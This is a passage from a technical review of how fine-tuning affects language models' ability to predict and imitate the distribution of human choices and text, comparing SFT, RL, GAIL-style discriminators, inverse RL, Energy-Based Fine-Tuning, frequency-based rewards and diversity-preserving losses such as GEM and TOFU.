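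Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning directly added 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but subtracted 1.74 points by making the predictions less spread out. The benefit did not extend to unpopular attitudes. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies.

Hu and colleagues, however, read the base models' predictions directly from the probabilities of the answer tokens, but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models did much better that way. A tuned model may correctly state that 70% of people would choose A and still choose A itself 99% of the time. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared the two methods in simulated surveys using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.011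 to 0.023 when models stated a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. SimBench is therefore good evidence that tuned models can estimate how groups answer, but weaker evidence about simulations in which each imagined person gives one answer.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) avoided this problem by reading token probabilities from both kinds of model. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a seller tells a buyer whether a product is good, and the buyer decides whether to believe the seller. They play 20 rounds, so the seller can gain or lose a reputation for honesty.

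Each model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and the human decisions. The base model predicted better than the tuned model in 213 of the 235 comparisons where at least one of them predicted well. When both received the same plain text, the base model still came out ahead five times as often as the tuned model. In bargaining games, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest.

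The result reversed for decisions people made only once. Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on simple one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. Even in the longer bargaining games, tuned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do. In the single-round games, the tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly than the base models' with the choices that game theory recommends (0.41 compared with 0.28). This shift helped because people's choices also correlated with the recommended ones, at 0.62. Over several rounds, people begin to retaliate, bluff and return favours, and the shift makes the predictions less accurate. The opponents in these longer games were language models. The players did not know this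 for certain, but it could have affected how they behaved.

The same distinction may explain why tuned models did so badly on Psych-201. Its transcripts include the participant's earlier choices, so nearly every prediction resembles a later round of a game, whereas SimBench's questions stand alone. If this is the reason, the base models' advantage should be much smaller on the first response in each transcript.

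### Training on the choices themselves

Fine-tuning on human behaviour can reverse the usual effect of post-training. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101. This dataset, the predecessor of Psych-201, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training was ordinary SFT, except that the loss counted only the tokens of human responses, so the model was not trained to write experimental instructions.

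Tuning lowered the average negative log-likelihood for participants outside the training data from 0.58 to 0.44. Models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks averaged 0.56 on the same measure. Tuning therefore raised the geometric mean probability of participants' actual responses from 56% to 64%. Cohen's d for this improvement was only 0.20, so effects that look small on that scale can still be useful.

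Centaur also predicted human choices better than Llama in unfamiliar experiments. When the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and Llama 0.63, where lower is better. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. In the later Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new tasks and found an average improvement of d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Supervised imitation can therefore make a model more human-like when the training examples record the behaviour in question, but ordinary SFT data mostly show how a good assistant answers.

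Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds on two slot machines, and the better machine changes halfway through. The player notices after a few rounds and switches once. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but it would never switch if it played on its own.

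Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. In a task like this one, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B did. But when each model played by itself, Centaur adapted less well than Llama after the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices well but didn't show this pattern when it played by itself. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

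The original Centaur paper reported more encouraging results from simulations of the horizon task. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the human 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Average rewards can match even if the patterns of choices differ, but the two findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. The errors are what one would expect from teacher forcing.

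*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. For studies it had not been trained on, the tuned model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human responses than the original model's. When the training data included some conditions of a study, predictions for its other conditions improved by 71%.

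To simulate an experiment, a model must also reproduce how much people's answers vary within each condition. Suppose a treatment raises the average answer by half a point and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, which gives an effect size of 0.5. If a model gets the average in each condition right but its simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the simulated effect size is 2.

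In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron to avoid such exaggeration. Individual answers from experiments are rarely public, so they trained it on virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages and standard deviations. Across 25 effects from eight new studies, Chiron's effect sizes were off by 0.22 on average, while those of leading general-purpose models were off by 1.25 to 3.90. Chiron also predicted individual behaviour with 50% accuracy, compared with 39–42% for the general-purpose models. These comparisons show that specialised training worked better than prompting an assistant, but they don't include an untuned base model.

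### Predicting a particular person

Researchers often try to make a model answer like a particular person by describing that person in the prompt. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues began each transcript with a short interview that gave details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores. This made almost no difference, with effects between d = −0.02 and d = 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. The result was the same in developmental experiments, where behaviour does depend on age.

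The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier choices, which may reveal more than a description would. The result is therefore weaker evidence about surveys, where a model often has only a description of the respondent.

A person's choices in one task can help predict their choices in another. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each completed several tasks. They fine-tuned a model to predict a participant's choices in one task from their choices in another. The model, Cross-Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur and the Qwen3 base models in all twelve combinations of tasks they reported. The improvement depended on giving the model earlier choices by the same person whose choices it was predicting.

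The gains were sometimes small. When the model predicted social decisions from a different kind of task, its negative log-likelihood was 1.16, compared with 1.18 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On this new dataset, Centaur beat that base model only in tasks where people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward, so its ability to generalise is limited. Qwen3 did far worse when it reasoned before answering. On trial-and-error tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 1.74 with reasoning, compared with 0.92 for its base model.

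### SFT and RL on human answers

Opinion surveys make good tests because they show how a large group divides over each question. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained base models to match the distribution of answers in groups such as Republicans or people in the southern United States. They minimised the forward KL divergence from the human answers to the model's probabilities, which is SFT with the full distribution as its target instead of one recorded answer.

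Error here is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which reflects both how much probability is misplaced and how far along the answer scale it would have to move. On topics outside the training data, tuning reduced the error from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama-3-70B. A uniform guess scored 0.178. Two samples of real respondents differed by 0.031, so the tuned models were still about three times as far from people as another human sample would be.

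A method can pick the most popular answer more often than another and still have a high error. An earlier method that combines several fine-tuned models did so more often than simple prompting, but its error was 0.285, worse than that of a uniform guess.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, compared SFT and RL on survey data. They gave Qwen3-4B a description of a respondent and a question. The SFT version learned to match answer distributions, while the RL version was rewarded for guessing the respondent's actual answer. The table shows results for new respondents on the questions used in training. The last column shows how well each demographic group's departure from the overall average in the model's answers correlates with its departure in people's answers.

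| Method | Individual answers guessed | JSD from group distributions | Match to group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall human distribution for everyone | 46% | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| No further tuning | 40% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| SFT on distributions | 47% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| RL for correct guesses | 52% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| RL for correct guesses and group frequencies | 52% | 0.068 | 0.33 |

SFT came by far the closest to the human distributions, while RL guessed more individual answers correctly. Arithmetic explains much of this difference. If 60% of a group choose A, a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% matches the group's distribution exactly but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A reward for correct guesses therefore pushes the model towards the majority answer, and a lower rate of correct guesses is partly a result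 of matching the distribution. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes to a prompt can create the same conflict.

But Ma and colleagues' SFT model matched the distributions mostly by giving similar answers for every group. It predicted differences between groups little better than a method that ignored the group descriptions. Suh and colleagues' models did respond to the group in the prompt. For example, they reproduced the human pattern in which people with similar levels of education give similar answers. Suh and colleagues had about 3,200 training questions, while Ma and colleagues had 174 and used a smaller model, which may not have been enough to learn how groups differ.

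On questions outside the training data, the SFT model was still closest to the human distributions, with a JSD of 0.031 compared with 0.103 for RL. However, it predicted fewer individual answers correctly than the untuned model (46% compared with 51%).

A reward for correct guesses makes more sense when each model represents a single person. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. With RL, the model wrote a short rationale and earned a reward if its answer matched the recorded one. With SFT, it learned from rationales paired with the recorded answers. Another language model wrote the rationales for the Swiss candidates and American voters.

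SFT alone beat RL alone in eight of the nine pairings of three language models with the three datasets, and SFT followed by RL was best in eight of the nine. The score gives equal weight to each possible answer. With Llama 3.1 8B and the Swiss candidates, SFT scored 63, RL 55 and SFT followed by RL 67, while random guessing would score 50. For the American voters, SFT followed by RL never scored above 46, while random guessing would score 33.

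Training one model per person could in principle simulate a population, but Berdoz and colleagues consider this too expensive at present for a representative sample. The models' errors also might not cancel out, because the models of Swiss candidates tended to be more centrist and more conservative than the candidates themselves.

RL and SFT can perform equally well if RL rewards the model for predicting the proportion of people who choose each option. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used about 14,500 choices between gambles. In one, people chose between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92, and about 71% took the gamble. The models predicted the percentage of people who would choose each option. The RL reward was one minus the difference between the predicted and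 actual proportions, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

On new problems, the mean squared error was 0.0144 for ordinary SFT, 0.0155 for SFT with Centaur's loss and 0.0148 for RL, with no significant differences. All three correspond to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. RL needed much more computation, because the model wrote 12 answers to each training problem, but the RL model produced explanations that psychologists can examine. As in SimBench, the models output percentages, so their low error doesn't mean that they would take the gamble 71% of the time if asked to choose.

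## Training methods that reward matching the human distribution

RL can bring a model closer to the text it imitates if the reward measures how well the model's output matches that text. In experiments on code and translation, models trained with one such method had lower surprisal on held-out reference texts than models trained with SFT, and solved about as many programming problems as models trained with RLVR. Other methods keep supervised training and change only its loss. Nearly all of this work has involved short texts, small models or tasks with only a few possible answers. A model can match people on everything the reward measures and still differ from them in other ways.

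### A classifier as the reward

The reward whose optimum is the human distribution P depends on the ratio P(y)/Q₀(y), which nobody can compute. A classifier that learns to tell human text from the model's text can estimate a similar ratio. If it trains on equal amounts of both, its best estimate of the probability that a person wrote y is

d(y) = P(y) / (P(y) + Q(y))

where Q is the model's current distribution. Suppose 70% of people answer a question with A and 30% with B, while the model answers A 90% of the time. Then d(A) = 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44, and d(B) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With d as the reward, B scores higher, so the model starts to answer B more often. Once the model matches the human split, both answers score 0.5 and neither has an advantage.

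An ordinary reward for an answer stays the same however often the model gives that answer. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the reward comes from a classifier, called a discriminator, that is trained to distinguish human output from the model's. This reward depends on the model's current output, so developers must keep retraining the discriminator.

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, adapted it to language models. They first tuned GPT-2 with SFT, then repeated this cycle:

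- GPT-2 writes a text for each prompt.
- A second language model, RoBERTa, compares this text with the human text for the same prompt and estimates how likely each is to be the human one. The probability it gives to GPT-2's text is the reward.
- RoBERTa trains on these pairs to become better at telling them apart.
- An RL algorithm called PPO makes GPT-2's high-scoring texts more probable, while limiting how far each update can move the model.

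To stabilise the process, they mixed in human texts with a fixed reward, which works much like adding some SFT.

The texts were short, averaging 11 to 27 tokens. For story endings, raters preferred TextGAIL's version in 60.5% of comparisons and the SFT version in 23.4%. TextGAIL's endings were also more varied, with 47% distinct two-word sequences compared with 41% for SFT. Raters had no significant preference for image captions or news. The news texts were the longest, and TextGAIL did not clearly beat SFT on automatic measures for them either. Wu and colleagues suspected that the discriminator's reward becomes less useful as texts get longer.

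These results show an improvement over SFT, but they are only indirect evidence of a closer match to people, because the raters judged single texts and the diversity scores had no human baseline.

Rosmine, who compared SFT at different temperatures, also tried TextGAIL. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* reports that TextGAIL outperformed SFT on 64-token texts, but that training became unstable at 1,024 tokens and many modifications failed to fix the instability. One likely difficulty is that each text receives a single score, which gives little information about which of its 1,024 tokens made it recognisable as machine-written.

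### Inverse RL without a discriminator

Inverse RL finds a reward under which the human examples would be the best possible behaviour, and trains the model to maximise it. GAIL does this with a discriminator. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses inverse soft Q-learning, which needs neither a discriminator nor samples from the model.

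The method treats the text so far, s, as a situation and the next token, a, as an action. It also needs a value V(s), an estimate of the total reward still to come from s. The model's own raw scores for the possible next tokens supply this value, as the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. SFT makes no use of that number, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The reward implied by the model's scores is then

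r(s, a) = log Q(a | s) + V(s) − γ · V(s′)

where s′ is the text after adding a, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Training minimises

loss = average of [−log Q(a | s) + λ · r(s, a)²], over human texts

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second keeps the implied rewards small, which links the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows it. Setting λ to zero gives plain SFT.

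This makes inverse RL updates almost as fast as SFT updates for small models. For the smallest T5 model that Wulfmeier and colleagues timed, an inverse RL update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL. Generating samples would have added another 443 milliseconds.

They tested models with up to three billion parameters on summarisation, translation and school-level maths problems. Inverse soft Q-learning was as accurate as SFT or slightly more so, and its outputs were usually more varied. When they trained on small subsets of the summarisation data, SFT overfitted but inverse soft Q-learning did not. GAIL worked on the T5 models only if training started from an SFT model, and it was very hard to stabilise on the newer PaLM 2 models.

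They also tried a version that includes some of the model's own samples, which made outputs considerably more varied but hardly more accurate. One reason they suggest is that a model cannot delete a token it has already written, so practice on its own mistakes doesn't teach it to undo them.

The implied reward reflected quality. In the version that included samples, a summary's total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with its word overlap with the reference summary, compared with −0.05 for a model trained with plain SFT. On maths problems, the correlation for the version that included samples was only 0.17, perhaps because the accuracy score depends entirely on the final number.

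On long web texts, Rosmine found that this method raised a four-billion-parameter model's judge score from 0.09 to 0.25 at a temperature of 0.9 (human text would score 1). But no single sampling setting beat the combined best SFT results used in the comparison with Distribution Fine Tuning.

### Energy-Based Fine-Tuning

A discriminator changes throughout training, so the model's training target keeps changing too. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), proposed in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, instead compares texts with a fixed measure. A frozen copy of the original model processes each text, and its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth form a long list of numbers, called the text's features, φ(y). EBFT aims to make the model's continuations of a given beginning have the same average features as the reference continuations.

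Let h be a reference continuation and μ the average features of the model's own continuations. The loss is the squared distance between them:

‖μ − φ(h)‖² = ‖μ‖² − 2 μ · φ(h) + ‖φ(h)‖²

The dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives a high value when the texts have similar features. Since μ is the sum of Q(y) · φ(y) over all possible continuations, raising Q(y) slightly changes the loss at a rate of 2 φ(y) · μ − 2 φ(y) · φ(h). The reward is the negative of this rate:

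r(y) = 2 φ(y) · φ(h) − 2 φ(y) · μ

The first term rewards similarity to the reference text. The second penalises similarity to the model's typical output, which the algorithm estimates from the model's other samples for the same beginning.

The training data usually contain only one reference per beginning, but that is enough to estimate the reward. Over many references, φ(h) averages to the mean features of the reference distribution. The loss also includes the variation among references, but changing the model doesn't affect that part.

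The two-answer example shows why the second term matters. Give A the features (1, 0) and B the features (0, 1), so that each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. If 70% of the references are A, the average rewards are:

| Model's share of A | First term only: A | First term only: B | Both terms: A | Both terms: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
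| 90% | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

With the first term alone, A always scores higher, so the model would end up giving only A. With both terms, A stops scoring higher once the model gives it 70% of the time. The paper also describes a variant that weakens the second term, for developers who want output closer to the references and can accept less variety. At half strength, the model in this example would give A 90% of the time.

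The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. EBFT sampled continuations of only eight tokens, starting from many points in each solution. RLVR rewarded programs that passed all their tests. The table shows the best result for each method:

| Method | Surprisal on new solutions (nats per token) | Feature distance | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
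|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

RLVR made the model better at programming but much worse at predicting the text of the reference solutions. EBFT matched RLVR's accuracy and improved both measures of fit. The difference in feature distance persisted for continuations far longer than the eight tokens used in training.

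On translation, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, EBFT again had the lowest surprisal (1.67, compared with 1.78 for SFT and 2.45 for RLVR). SFT lowered surprisal relative to the base model but raised the feature distance from 0.637 to 0.690, while EBFT reduced it to 0.578. The SFT result is direct evidence that a model can get better at predicting reference text while the text it generates becomes less like the reference.

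EBFT achieved lower surprisal than SFT, which is unexpected because SFT minimises surprisal directly. The paper's explanation is a step called whitening, which rescales the features so that a few of them do not dominate. With whitening, the loss approximates KL divergence when the model is already close to the data. This explains why EBFT should lower surprisal, but not why it should do so more than SFT. EBFT may generalise better, since SFT minimises surprisal on the training texts and these scores come from new ones. However, on a collection of Python code without questions, the two methods had almost the same surprisal (0.499 and 0.501) and feature distance, although EBFT still solved more problems.

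Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that the method needs no test of correctness. It could therefore be used on stories, emails or conversations, which have no correct answer for RLVR to check. The published experiments cover only code and translation, with models of at most seven billion parameters, and the paper describes only the translation data as human-curated. The code results therefore show a close match to the training data, but not necessarily to people.

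The experiments also used a modified reward that normalises the features in the first term but not in the second, so the two terms don't balance exactly at the reference frequencies, unlike in the table. Each EBFT update takes longer than an SFT update because EBFT has to generate text during training.

### Rewards based on answer frequencies

When there are only a few possible answers and the desired frequencies are known, a program can count answers instead of comparing features. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, reward each sampled answer with

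r = 2 · (target share of the answer − its share among the other samples)

This is the reward from the two-answer table, with the target share in place of the references. GRPO already draws a group of samples for each prompt, so it can use this reward without other changes.

The simpler method of scoring the whole group by how well it matches the target gives GRPO nothing to learn from, because every sample gets the same reward and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each one. Comparing several groups with one another does not solve the problem. Suppose a coin should land heads 0.5% of the time and each group has 64 tosses. A group with one head is 1.6% heads, which is further from the target than a group with none. On average, a model that never gives heads therefore scores better than one that gives heads 0.5% of the time.

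Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could usually state the requested distribution correctly but not sample from it. For a coin that should give heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training with the frequency reward reduced this to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. The best prompting or sampling method that Arabi and colleagues tested removed only 19% of the overall error. SFT on the exact target probabilities can also teach a model to sample correctly, but in their experiments it damaged the model's general abilities.

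Developers often want a model's answers to be correct and also to come in the right mix. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve maths problems while writing its solutions in five languages equally often. They did the same with programming problems, using five programming languages. They first used SFT to teach the model to use all five languages in each task, since it otherwise wrote almost every maths solution in English and every program in Python.

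When rewarded only for correctness, the model drifted from this even mix towards Chinese on one set of maths problems, Spanish on the other, and Python on the programming problems. Adding a reward for matching the target frequencies kept the languages close to the target, with a typical Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.01 on the maths problems. Typical accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone, partly because the model was better at some languages than others.

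They also compared rewards based on different distance measures. If a language should appear 20% of the time but appears only 2% of the time, the squared-distance reward is 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, leaving out a factor of two. The reverse-KL reward is log(0.2/0.02) ≈ 2.3, and the forward-KL reward is 0.2/0.02 − 1 = 9. The KL rewards therefore push the model much harder to produce answers that are too rare. Squared distance gave the worst fit in most comparisons, and no other measure was best in every comparison.

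None of these rewards can bring back an answer that the model no longer produces at all. If all 16 samples are in Spanish, they all receive the same frequency reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. Some runs reduced a wanted language to less than 2% of the output.

The targets in these experiments were arbitrary, but Ma and colleagues, whose survey results appeared in the previous section, used actual human frequencies. Their program keeps a running average of how often the model gives each answer for each demographic group. For each simulated respondent, it randomly picks one of that person's groups, such as Republicans or people over 65. If the answers have no natural order, the reward is the share of people in that group who gave the chosen answer, minus the share of the time the model gives it for that group. The model receives a further reward if it guesses the respondent's actual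 answer.

On questions absent from training, the frequency reward lowered the divergence from human answers from 0.103 to 0.088, with almost no change in accuracy, but SFT still matched human answers much more closely. The reward for correct guesses probably explains part of this gap. Suppose 60% of a group choose A, and the model cannot tell its members apart. A guess of A is right 20 percentage points more often than a guess of B, so A still earns more reward when the model already answers A 60% of the time. With both rewards weighted equally, as in the experiment, A and B earn the same reward only when the model answers A 70% of the time. If 75% of the group choose A, the rewards favour always answering A.

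*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more general scheme that first estimates the best target distribution over answers, then uses GRPO with a reward based on each sampled answer's probability under that target.

### Changing only the supervised loss

Sampling during training is slow, so some researchers have tried to preserve variety with a different supervised loss. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced GEM, which changes how much probability each competing token loses when the model learns from an example.

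Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. SFT raises the third token's score by 0.8 and lowers the others by their probabilities, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. GEM first sharpens the probabilities, as sampling at a low temperature would. At a temperature of 0.7, they become about 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06, so GEM raises the third token's score by 0.83 and lowers the others by 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06. GEM lowers the least probable token's score less than SFT does, which protects alternatives the model learned in pretraining that this example doesn't contain.

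GEM's updates also shrink sooner as the correct token becomes more likely. If that token already has a probability of 0.9 and there is one alternative, SFT still moves each score by 0.10 units, while GEM moves it by 0.04.

The model that minimises this loss is flatter than its training data. In theory, sampling from a GEM-trained model at a temperature of 0.7 would reverse this and give the same distribution as SFT at temperature 1. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two methods differ in practice because fine-tuning ends long before either reaches its optimum.

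When Li and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GEM raised the entropy of its output from 0.42 to 0.76. On short programming problems, the success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 33%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.5% to 82.5%. GEM also caused less forgetting, as the model's average score on six general tests fell by 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for SFT.

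The TOFU loss, which Klypa and Cherednichenko built partly on GEM, also gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This addresses their other explanation for the loss of variety, that SFT neglects rare patterns in the tuning data. The weighting comes from focal loss, which computer-vision researchers use when some categories are rare. With a typical exponent of 2, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets about 42 times as much weight as one with a probability of 0.9.

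They measured overlap between stories with Self-BLEU and had a language model rate quality out of 5. These are the results for OLMo-2-13B:

| Training | Overlap between stories | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 |

Both losses brought the variety of wording back to roughly the base model's level, but quality was slightly lower than with SFT. The drop was sometimes larger on maths problems. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, TOFU raised the share of school-level problems solved in at least one attempt from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the success rate of single attempts from 60.1% to 46.8%.

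Neither study compared the output with human text, so the extra variety may not be human-like. TOFU also has no clear target distribution, as Klypa and Cherednichenko acknowledge. If 70% of the training answers are A and 30% are B, a model trained with TOFU would settle at answering A about 57% of the time, using the same temperature and exponent as above. This is further from the data than GEM's 64%.

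### Differences the reward does not measure

A model can match the average features of human text without matching its distribution. Suppose the only feature is formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If half of all people write emails at 0 and the other half at 1, a model that always writes at 0.5 has the same average and earns a perfect score. Adding the square of formality as a second feature reveals the difference, because its average is 0.5 for people and 0.25 for the model.

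*Matching Features, Not Tokens* states that if the features are rich enough that two distributions with the same feature averages must be identical, the loss reaches zero only when the model equals the reference distribution. The paper suggests that its own features come close to meeting this condition, but they cannot meet it exactly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ continuations of eight tokens, while the features are only a few thousand numbers. Each number places one constraint on the model's probabilities, so an enormous range of distributions satisfies all the constraints.

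EBFT can close this gap in principle by adding the SFT loss, which has its minimum only at the true distribution. Even without that loss, training on features alone lowered the model's surprisal on new solutions to about 0.25, less than with SFT, although the reward didn't measure surprisal. The features must therefore have captured much more about the text than their own averages. Features from a network with random weights worked only modestly worse, so the method doesn't seem to depend on choosing exactly the right ones.

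Survey data show a clearer failure. In the study by Ma and colleagues, using the overall human distribution for everyone gave the best average fit, because most groups answer much like the population as a whole.

Rewarding the model for matching each group helps, but the same problem recurs within each group. Suppose older men and younger women all answer yes to a question, while younger men and older women all answer no. If these four groups are the same size, then men, women, older people and younger people each split evenly. A model that answers yes half the time for everyone matches all of these splits but predicts individual answers no better than chance. Ma and colleagues matched only single attributes, because most combinations contain too few respondents to estimate their frequencies reliably.

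A developer can't list every way that long generated texts might differ from human ones. Rosmine's Distribution Fine Tuning, for example, came closer to human content than SFT did but still produced stray foreign characters. A discriminator can learn to detect differences that nobody specified. But this requires the reward to keep changing during training, which Wu and colleagues identify as a source of the instability that has so far confined the method to short texts.
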